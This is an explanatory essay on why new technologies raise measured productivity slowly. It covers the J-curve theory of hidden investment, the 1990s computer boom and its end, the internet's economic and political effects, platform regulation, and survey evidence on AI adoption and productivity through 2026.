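Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed the idea of a costly transition into a theory of how productivity statistics go wrong. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians record an investment. When it spends the same money teaching its staff to work in a new way, they count the wages but mostly record no investment, even though the firm expects to benefit from the training for years.

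Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to design a new ordering system and teach everyone to use it. In the fourth year all 100 are making goods again, and the system lets them produce 4% more than they originally did.

| Year | Employees making goods | Output statisticians count | Output including work on the new system |
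|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 90 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 4 | 100 | $10.4 million | $10.4 million |

Measured output per employee falls by 10% in the second year, then jumps by almost 16% in the fourth. On a graph, it forms a rough J, dipping and then climbing above its starting point. But the company never became less productive. Its ten designers were making an asset that cost $2 million, and the extra $400,000 a year is the return on it. Because statisticians never recorded the asset, they attribute the extra output to a rise in total factor productivity. They understate productivity growth while the company is building the system and overstate it when the system starts to raise output.

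In a whole economy some firms are always starting such projects while others finish them, so the errors partly cancel out. What remains depends on whether investment is growing faster than the stock of past investment. For one kind of asset, the formula is:

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (gI − gK)

Here growth means growth in total factor productivity. The variable m is the total value a firm creates for each dollar of visible investment, including the value of the hidden training and redesign that go with it. The variable s is the share of national output spent on visible investment. Investment grows at the rate gI, and the stock built up from past investment grows at the rate gK.

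Suppose software spending is 1% of output and each dollar of it goes with nine dollars of hidden investment. If spending grows by 15% a year while the stock of software grows by 10%, measured productivity growth is too low by 0.45 percentage points (9 × 1% × 5%). If spending growth later drops to 4% while the stock is still growing by 8%, measured growth is too high by 0.36 points. When both grow at the same rate, there is no error, however large the hidden investment is. This is why the 2018 draft found almost no distortion from research and development, which firms had been funding at a steady pace for decades.

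To estimate m, economists compare firms' stock market values with the assets on their books. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computer equipment went with about $12 of market value (standard error about $4). Investors would not pay $12 for a dollar's worth of machines, so they must have been paying for something else in the company. The draft borrowed a slightly lower figure, $10, because Brynjolfsson and his co-authors lacked comparable data on each firm's software.

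The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures showed, once the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software is counted. If this is right, American firms had built up a large, unrecorded stock of procedures and skills.

The estimate depends heavily on investors being right. A company can also have a high market value because it has few competitors, or because its shares are in a bubble, as many technology shares were in 2000. The formula would then count monopoly profits or investors' excessive optimism as useful knowledge. The firm-level evidence makes it very likely that some hidden investment exists, but it is also consistent with a much smaller total.

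### The end of the boom

The productivity boom came a little over forty years after the first commercial computers went on sale in the early 1950s, almost the same wait as for electricity. Krugman recalls that by about 1997 economists were telling one another that Paul David had been right, and he expected fast growth to last much longer than it did. By about 2005 productivity growth had fallen to roughly half its peak rate, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in a chapter on AI, described this as a return of the Solow paradox.

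Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019. The slowdown in productivity growth began before the 2008 financial crisis, while broadband and smartphones were spreading.

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), Krugman criticises the habit of predicting the effects of new technology mainly from electrification. He wants people to give equal weight to the "disappointingly early petering out" of the computer boom, which provided only about ten good years. He also mentions the larger boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on any radical new technology. A long delay is therefore not evidence that a large reward will follow. An economist in 1998 who reasoned from electrification would have understood why the computer boom was late but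 would have had no warning that it would end so soon.

Even so, nine years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.4% raised output per hour by about 13%. Information technology accounted for about 9 percentage points of that, if Oliner and Sichel's two thirds applied throughout. Brynjolfsson attributes much of the gain to large business systems that linked a company's orders, stock and accounts. A retailer that connects its tills to its warehouses keeps the saving for good, but it can make that connection only once. On this account, computers in the 1990s produced a one-time gain, as the light bulb had, spread over about a decade. The quarter of a point that came from making better chips might not last either, since it depended on manufacturers continuing to improve at an exceptional pace.

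The simplest version of the J-curve theory makes the end of the productivity boom harder to explain. In the 2018 draft, official annual growth in total factor productivity was 1.23 percentage points lower after 2004 than during the boom. Correcting for hidden investment increases the drop to 1.68 points, because the correction adds 0.9 points to annual growth during the boom but only 0.45 afterwards. This result assumes that each dollar of visible investment always goes with the same amount of hidden investment, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors later revised their estimates.

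They also considered whether firms had begun a second J-curve by investing in AI. To account for all the lost GDP growth in 2017, firms would have needed about $107 billion of hidden AI investment, roughly three to four times their visible spending on it. That is possible, but visible spending had been several times smaller only a few years before, so AI can't explain a slowdown that had begun more than ten years earlier.

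The slowdown was also too widespread to have been caused only by the end of an American computer boom. Syverson (2022) reports, in slides titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, that growth was slower after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. Growth slowed in most of Europe even though it had not sped up there beforehand. Gordon's view that digital technology is less useful than electricity or running water fits the American record fairly well, but a cause that has little to do with computers would fit the other countries better.

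### Managers, skilled workers and owners

Researchers have measured computers' effects on productivity and pay much more carefully than their effect on authority. If, as the American takeovers suggest, computers raised productivity most where bosses were readier to promote, reward and dismiss people, then information was most valuable to managers who could act on it. A manager who can see each salesperson's weekly results but can't change anyone's pay has gained little from the computer. This kind of authority came from employment contracts and company policy, and the computer made it more valuable. The title of a blog post about the study, *For Useful Computers, You Have To Fire People*, overstates the finding, since dismissal was only one of the practices the researchers scored.

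Other evidence suggests that some decisions moved down the hierarchy. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms with more information technology tended to delegate more to individuals and teams, and to employy better educated staff. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a firm can let a team decide how to do a job while monitoring its results more closely and tying rewards more strongly to them. The team then has more control over its own work but no more say in how the company uses its profits.

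Skilled workers seem to have earned more as well. The economist Alan Krueger estimated in 1993 that Americans who used a computer at work were paid 10% to 15% more than similar people who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke then found that German workers who used pencils earned a comparable premium, which the pencils are unlikely to have caused. Employers probably gave computers to people who were already valuable, so we can't use Krueger's figure to measure how much bargaining power computers gave them.

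Shareholders had a claim on whatever the firm did not pay out in wages or pass on to customers through lower prices. The $12 of market value for each dollar of computer equipment suggests that investors expected shareholders to keep much of the gain, though part of that valuation was 1990s optimism. Median household income, meanwhile, barely rose between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s. Part of the hidden asset was employees' knowledge, and an experienced programmer could bargain for a share of the return by threatening to leave, but the software, customer records and redesigned procedures stayed with the company.

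## The internet: fast adoption, modest growth and a shift in political power

In 1995, just before American productivity growth picked up, about one American adult in seven used the internet. The share reached 52% in 2000, 76% in 2010 and 97% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 58% less than three years later, according to infoDOCKET's *New Report from Pew Internet* (2014). ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that about 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the internet.

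### Existing wires and cheap devices

Most American farms had to wait for power lines before they could use electricity, but the internet could use lines that telephone companies had already built. In *Understanding Why Universal Service Obligations May Be Unnecessary*, Downes and Greenstein found that by the autumn of 1998, with very little government subsidy, more than nine in ten Americans lived where several internet providers competed. Cheap access then meant a local telephone call to a provider. Only 1% of adults had home broadband in March 2000, but about half had it by late 2007, mostly over upgraded telephone and cable television lines.

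The devices were also cheap compared with a factory's motors. A family with a computer needed only a modem, and many people bought a smartphone when they would have replaced their old phone anyway. Office workers could send email from their existing desks. Uses that required new buildings spread much more slowly. Online shops, which needed warehouses and delivery networks, made under 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and only about 16% in 2024.

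Even access took a long time to reach the last users. In 2000, 70% of American adults under 30 used the internet but only 14% of those over 65, and people in rich households were more than twice as likely to use it as people in poor ones. If adoption had followed the standard S-shaped curve from its 1995 and 2000 levels, 90% of American adults would have been online by about 2006, but they didn't reach 90% until 2019. Going from 10% to 90% therefore took roughly 25 years, not much less than the 31 years for electric motors in factories, although internet adoption is measured in people and motor adoption in horsepower. Researchers had been using the internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, since 1969.

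### Klein's column on the "Matrix" theory of the mind

American productivity growth fell by about half after 2004, as broadband was spreading. In a May 2023 New York Times column, *Beyond the ‘Matrix’ Theory of the Mind*, Ezra Klein asked why the internet had not made economies grow faster when it gave most people access to nearly all recorded human knowledge.

Klein thinks the internet could have raised productivity in two ways. It could help people do their existing work faster, which he thinks explains some of the growth between 1995 and 2005. It could also make people cleverer as a group by letting them share ideas. He considers this second effect more important but also more disappointing, because the internet distracts people too. Gloria Mark, who studies how people use computers, found that they spent an average of 2.5 minutes on one screen in 2004. By 2012 her average for a single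 task was 75 seconds, and it has since fallen to about 47. Each switch disrupts their work, because they must recall what they were doing and may still be thinking about the previous task.

The internet also produced more for people to read. Mark told Klein that "our processing capability is the bottleneck", much as Simon had argued about attention in 1971. Email and office chat made messages easier to send, but somebody had to deal with them all. Klein expected AI to make this worse. A group opposed to a new housing development could use a chatbot to write a 1,000-page complaint, and an official would have to answer it. Officials could use AI to summarise the complaint, but then one machine would be padding text and another shortening it, with little benefit to anyone.

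Klein's title refers to the film *The Matrix*, in which people learn kung fu by downloading it into their heads. He thinks we wrongly imagine that knowledge works like this. Someone who spends nine hours reading a biography connects it with other things they know and has new thoughts. A summary saves time by removing this thinking. On this view, access to information adds little to a society's intelligence unless people have the time and concentration to think about it.

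The timing and breadth of the slowdown both fit Klein's explanation, since productivity growth fell in most rich countries while people in all of them were going online. But Mark's figures show how often people switch tasks, not how much work they finish, and some switching is useful, such as checking a spreadsheet while writing a report. Klein's other evidence is mostly his own experience, including his doubt that he wrote the column any faster than he would have in 1970.

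Distraction would also have to waste a lot of working time to explain the whole slowdown. Suppose people spend half of all working hours at a screen, and distraction grew to waste an extra 10% of that time over twelve years. Output per hour would be about 5% lower by the end, reducing growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year, but growth actually fell by about 1.5 points. Distraction would have to keep getting worse to keep growth down.

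### Industries the internet barely changed

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, written in early 2023, the economist Eli Dourado asked what digital technology could do for each large industry. He found that in several, computers did not address the main problem.

The main housing problem in big cities is local rules about what people may build. Energy companies face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits before they can build a power line or a solar farm. In transport, the United States had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years, and the government opposed smaller crews on freight trains. The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of problems in how the industry works. Dourado had also expected the internet to weaken estate agents, but they still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. The agents' national association agreed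 in 2024 to change its commission rules after losing a lawsuit.

Media is the exception, because hardly anyone needs permission to publish. Dourado had two television channels as a child in Portugal and now has perhaps a million times as much to watch and read. But media makes up about 2% of the world economy, so if the internet halved the cost of everything it produces, the gain would be only about 1% of output. A 10% saving in American health care would be worth nearly twice that share of the US economy, because health care accounts for about 18% of it.

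This explains why a remarkable technology might add little to growth, but it doesn't explain why growth fell after 2004, because planning rules and clinical trials were already slow during the boom. Dourado suggests that the boom came from the opening of China's economy, not from computers. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that British workplaces taken over by American companies gained from computers. Many of his examples are also specific to the United States, but the slowdown happened in other countries too.

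Dourado's argument still explains the limits of digital technology better than Klein's, because it identifies large parts of the economy that faster communication could not improve much. On Dourado's account, a cleverer tool does little to help when a neighbour, a regulator or a trade association has the authority to refuse permission. Klein's argument applies best to office work, where the internet changed a great deal, but less than people had hoped.

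### Benefits without a price

GDP counts what people pay for, so a free online map or encyclopedia can make people better off without raising GDP. It may lower GDP if people stop buying the paper version. Economists measure the missing benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay $100 for shoes that cost $70 gains $30 of consumer surplus.

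Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, estimated this gain for free services by offering people money to give them up. They asked a representative sample of American Facebook users whether they would leave the site for a month for a payment of between $1 and $1,000. One in every 200 people had their choice carried out, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Half the users would have left for about $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to show that the value had fallen.

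The researchers then asked a much larger sample about losing whole categories of service for a year, this time without paying anyone. The median values in 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), published on an economics blog, describes the figure for search engines as hard to believe, since it was more than half of the median American's yearly income. People can ask for more money to give up a service than they could ever pay to keep it, and some may have been imagining how they would do their jobs without a search engine when everyone else still had one.

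Even large benefits may not explain the productivity slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019), in *GDP-B*, calculated that including Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to a broader measure of American growth. Making up the 1.5 points that growth lost would take 14 to 30 services as valuable as Facebook. The comparison would also have to count earlier free benefits, including those of the boom years. *How much is social media worth?*, another study that paid people to stop using Facebook, cites an estimate that eBay gave its buyers a surplus of $7 billion in 2003, about 0.06% of American GDP.

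The payment people want for giving up a service may also exaggerate how much good it does, because nobody wants to be the only one to leave. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave together. This suggests that students stayed on TikTok largely because other students did.

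### Barlow's declaration and the new protest movements

Many early enthusiasts expected the internet to change politics more than the economy. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." Barlow argued that they could not use physical force to impose their laws online, because people had no bodies there.

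Barlow was protesting against an American law, signed that day, that made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down its main restrictions on speech in 1997, so internet users owed this early freedom to a branch of government. Another part of the law, known as Section 230, survived. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, so companies could publish billions of posts without checking each one. Barlow also overlooked that governments can reach the homes of internet users and the offices, staff and bank accounts of internet companies.

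The internet made protests easier to organise. In November 2011, four young people used a Twitter account to keep ten field hospitals supplied during clashes in Cairo. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who tells their story in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), argues that organising this quickly can leave a movement weak. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington needed months of planning and had years of campaigning behind them, and in the process they learned to make decisions together. Compared with a crowd that gathers within days, they gave politicians much more reason to think they might also be able to win an election or run a long boycott.

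Tufekci was in Istanbul in 2013 when protesters occupied Gezi Park to stop the government from building on it. Millions joined demonstrations across Turkey. The government eventually offered to talk, but the protesters had no leaders with the authority to accept an offer and disagreed about who could speak for them. Police cleared the park. The protesters did save the park from development, but the ruling party won the next year's elections.

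Tufekci relies on case studies, and broader data are consistent with her argument but do not prove it. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about 65% of non-violent campaigns to overthrow a government had succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34% since 2010. Governments had also learned to use the internet for surveillance and propaganda, so weak organisation may not be the main cause of the decline.

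Nepal is an exception. In September 2025 its government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people angry about corruption organised mass protests. Police killed at least 19 protesters on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second. More than 100,000 people then joined a server on the chat service Discord, where they voted for a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, as interim leader. She took office that week. The protesters had managed to choose someone to represent them, although the president still had to appoint Karki, and the army took part in the talks.

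### Censorship in China

China's government has worked hard to prevent such protests. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied how the government decides which online posts to delete. Chinese censors read most posts by hand, so the researchers could copy posts with automated software before the censors reached them. They collected almost 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011. They later checked a random sample of about 127,000 to see which had disappeared.

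Censors had removed about 13% of posts, usually within a day. Whether a post criticised the government made little difference. When a topic involved protests or people with a record of organising them, the censors removed about 80% of posts, whether they attacked or defended the state. On sensitive policies such as the one-child rule, they removed only about 10% of either kind. They left up a post saying that a city's officials all had mistresses and cared nothing for human life, but removed one that praised the government's housing policy and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings.

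King and colleagues conclude that the government can tolerate complaints as long as people do not act on them together. They describe Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains". The government may even find complaints useful, since they reveal which local officials are incompetent. A false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation had nothing to do with politics, but it sent crowds to the shops and the censors removed it.

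The study could not measure what people were afraid to write, and it left out short posts on services like Twitter. Other researchers disagree about the censors' aims, and *Dilemma of Criticism* cites work which found that the Communist Party also tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The rules became stricter in 2013, when Chinese courts gained the power to imprison someone for a defamatory post that others share 500 times.

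The government achieved this control by making website owners responsible for censorship, and could fine them or close them down. It did not run most of the sites itself. Each site employed up to 1,000 censors. The system still failed to prevent demonstrations against covid lockdowns in several cities in November 2022. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, although the lockdowns were also damaging the economy and no longer containing the virus.

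### Mobile internet and trust in government

Where governments did not censor the internet, it seems to have reduced public support for many of them. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps showing where 3G had arrived between 2008 and 2017. 3G was the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. The researchers compared changes in opinion in regions that got 3G earlier with changes in regions that got it later.

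In an average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade. Confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points as a result, from an average of 51%. That implies a fall of about 6.4 points if coverage went from 0% to 100%. The share of people who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77%.

Opinion had not started to change before 3G arrived, as it would have if phone companies had expanded first in places where people were already losing patience with the government. The researchers got similar results using differences in 3G coverage caused by lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks for reasons unrelated to politics. 3G also did not reduce trust in the local police, whose work people can judge without the internet.

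The details suggest many people were learning something true. 3G had no effect on approval where the government censored the internet, and a larger effect where it censored only newspapers and television. Real corruption scandals changed opinion more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G made people think better of their government. Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false stories contributed, but they describe how Jair Bolsonaro's supporters spread such stories on WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 presidential election.

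They also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries. The spread of 3G reduced governing parties' share of the vote by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, but other opposition parties gained nothing. Better information about corruption can't fully explain this, because it should have helped any party that was out of office. Governing parties lost support even when they were populists themselves. Mobile internet therefore made it harder to stay in power and helped populist challengers win it, but elections still decided who governed.

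### How platforms gained power over attention

A few companies came to control how people find information and one another, partly because each new user makes a network more useful to the rest. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their experiment with students in a European laboratory, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month but only 18 cents to give up Skype, although both could carry messages and calls. The students explained that their families, friends and classmates arranged their lives on WhatsApp. A rival could not copy that network by writing better software. Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion, two years after buying Instagram for $1 billion.

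In 2021 Google paid Apple, Samsung and other companies $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. About half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Microsoft's search engine received about 80% of searches on Edge, the Microsoft browser where it is the default, compared with about 6% in the country as a whole. This comparison may overstate the effect of a default, because people who keep Edge may be less likely to change their settings, but Google evidently thought the effect was large enough to justify the payments.

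The companies' influence over votes is smaller and harder to measure. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Researchers estimated that this produced 340,000 extra votes, fewer than six for every thousand people who saw it. In 2020 other researchers switched some of a group of more than 20,000 Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest with the usual one. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the site, but their political attitudes did not measurably differ. Fewer than 340,000 votes can decide a close election, so even a weak influence matters if one company can exert it on a whole country.

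Platforms can also cut people off from their audiences. In January 2021, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts while he was still president. He had about 88 million followers on Twitter. But he won the 2024 election, and in January 2025 he again took charge of the government that regulated Facebook's owner, Meta. That month, Meta paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit he had brought over the suspension.

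### What courts and regulators have done

In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, but still allowed it to pay for default placement. Both sides appealed in early 2026. In a separate ruling in April 2025, another judge found that Google also held illegal monopolies in technology for selling advertising space on websites.

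The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, did worse against Meta. It sued in 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that Meta did not have a monopoly, and the commission appealed in January 2026. By the time of the ruling, Americans were spending only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends, and much of the rest watching the kind of videos they could find on TikTok. TikTok had taken users from Meta before the court reached a decision, which suggests that power over attention is less secure than ownership of a power line.

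The European Union tried writing rules in advance. Since March 2024 its Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users choose their browser and search engine, among other things. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the rules. Apple's fine was less than 0.2% of its yearly sales, although the law allows fines of up to 10%.

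Governments have acted more forcefully when they objected to who owned a platform or who used it. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American service or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. President Trump repeatedly delayed the ban while his officials negotiated a sale. In January 2026 a new company controlled by non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American operations, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20%. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts, and within about a month the platforms had closed or restricted 4.7 million of these accounts.

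## AI up to December 2026: adoption, productivity and political influence

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could use it with the phones, computers and internet connections they already had. Generative AI therefore began with most of the advantages that had helped the internet spread.

Its capability has grown very quickly since then, and in 2026 AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, they include the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a $1 million prize. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximate answer is as hard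 to find as an exact one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* in October. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Outside mathematics, models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Most work in the economy requires someone to trust the result, change a routine or apply for a licence, whereas a mathematical proof requires little from other people.

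### Who uses AI, and how much

TechInformed reported on three American surveys of AI use at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it.

All three figures could be right. Suppose an economy has 98 firms with five employees each and two firms with 1,000. If only the two large firms use AI, 2% of firms use it, but 80% of workers have an employer that does. Many of those workers may never use it themselves.

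The surveys also ask different people different questions. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, points out that the executives' survey includes too many large firms and asks executives about their own use of AI first, which may encourage them to say that their firm uses it. Even these executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with AI, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries and found that 69% of firms used it.

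The most recent American figures cover both individuals and businesses. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* follows individuals, and Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) chart results from the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which runs every two weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI.

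| Measure | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 60.8% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Employed people who use it for work | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Workers who used it for work in the previous week | 37.1% | 2025–26 | Bick and colleagues |
| Adults who use AI at least six days a week | 19% | August 2026 | Edelman |
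| Working hours that people spend using it | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | average of six surveys to October 2026 | Willison |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | over 50% | September 2026 | St. Louis Fed |

The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026, and near-daily use more than doubled between March and August 2026. But the share of employed people who use generative AI for work was about the same in August 2026 as in November 2025, when it was 40.7%, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). It reached 45.2% in May before falling to 40.5% in August. A fall of nearly five points in three months is large for surveys of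 several thousand people, and it may come from a change in who answered. The simplest reading is that existing users are using AI more often while few new workers have started.

The Census figures are not directly comparable over longer periods because the bureau has changed its question. It originally asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes in late 2025. When it asked about use in any business function instead, the figure jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau changed the wording again and now asks whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI".

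AI use is also limited within most jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that AI is used by at least a fifth of workers in more than 80% of occupations, but by at least half of workers in only 40%. Fewer than 3% of individual tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. People who do nearly the same work therefore often differ in whether they use AI, so its technical limits can't be the only obstacle.

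### Encouragement from employers

In early 2026, according to Bick and colleagues, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across six European countries, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The difference in time spent was larger. Americans used AI for 5.2% of their working time, about twice the share for British, Dutch and Swedish workers and more than three times that for German, French and Italian workers.

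Everyone in these countries could buy much the same models. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size, age and education account for 55% of the gap in adoption. Whether employers encourage their staff to use AI accounts for most of the rest. Among workers given neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those whose employers encouraged them used AI, compared with 10% of the others. Training made no measurable difference after controlling for encouragement and tools.

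Encouragement to use AI was most common in firms that rewarded good performance and dealt with poor performance. The same practices seem to have helped American multinationals get more out of computers than their European rivals. The evidence is weaker for AI because nobody has followed workplaces through a change of owner. Firms also have more reason to encourage AI where it is useful, and workers who already like AI may be more likely to notice the encouragement.

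### AI at the same age as computers and the internet

The Harvard University tracker estimates that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. It has also spread faster than the internet did. About 52% of American adults used the internet in 2000, five years after it opened fully to commercial traffic, while about 61% of working-age adults used generative AI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. The true difference is a little smaller, since the internet figure includes people over 65, who were less likely to be online. Pew Research Center (2026) found that older adults were also less likely to use chatbots. In February 2026, 63% of adults under 50 used them, compared with about 40% of those aged 50 to 64.

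This early lead is weak evidence of when the economic effects will arrive. Opening a chatbot costs nothing, while a worker in 1985 could use a computer only if the employer had spent thousands of dollars on one. A worker who had a computer probably also used it for more than 5% of the day. Measured by hours of use, AI may be no further along than computers were at the same age.

### Productivity, with and without the business cycle

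American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is faster than the 1.3% average of 2005–2016 but slower than the 2.8% of the computer boom. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), so the previous three quarters averaged only about 1.6%. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of just 0.3%.

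Output per hour can rise without any new technology. When orders increase, a warehouse may have its existing staff pack 1,000 boxes a day instead of 900 before it hires anyone. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure that tries to remove this effect. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey notes in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that productivity grew at a 1.8% annual rate in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 0.2% over the year on the adjusted measure. Part of that gap arises because he compares a single quarter with a whole year, and his figures predate the strong third quarter of 2026. Still, International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites other Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment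 and labour. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread.

Gains are easier to find in individual industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI appeared, productivity in the sector that includes software and media has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But this sector also sells AI, and its customers may have gained much less than it has, as Gordon argued happened with computers in the 1990s.

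Bick and colleagues studied all industries and found that, in the United States, an industry with a 10 percentage point higher share of workers using AI had 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to its earlier trend. The results for Europe were similar. They found no such relationship in Europe between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was available, which makes it less likely that the industries now using AI were already pulling ahead.

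But the estimate is too large to be AI's effect alone. If it applied to the whole economy, AI use by 43% of workers would have raised productivity by about 12.5%, which is more than productivity's total growth over those three years. Industries that adopted AI early must have had other advantages. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) also found that AI raised productivity in its main model, but the result was less robust under other specifications.

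Workers' own estimates are lower. The researchers asked people who had used AI in the previous week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. On average, users in the seven countries spent 3.2 hours a week with AI and saved 1.9 hours. In the United States, users saved 6.1% of their working hours. Since 37.1% of workers were users, this was about 2.3% of all workers' hours. If workers used all this time to produce more, AI would have added a little over half a percentage point a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release. That is close to what Oliner and Sichel attributed to information technology during the years of the Solow paradox.

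Some of the saved time presumably goes into longer breaks or less urgent work. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives reported productivity gains, but that measured gains were smaller than perceived ones.

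Frey attributes the modest results to what he calls a verification tax. If AI cuts the drafting of a contract from five hours to one, but a lawyer then spends three hours checking it, the saving is one hour instead of four. Lawyers who skip the check can embarrass their firm. In 2026, opposing lawyers found invented citations in an emergency motion filed by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm. Frey also cites a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects. Current models far surpass the early 2025 tools used in that trial, but it still gives reason to be wary of surveys, because the programmers afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

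Checking is easiest where a machine can do it, as with formal proofs and, to a lesser extent, software with good automatic tests. This helps explain why AI's most impressive results are in mathematics and programming. Where a person has to take responsibility for the answer, better models will reduce checking only when clients, insurers and courts accept that less is needed.

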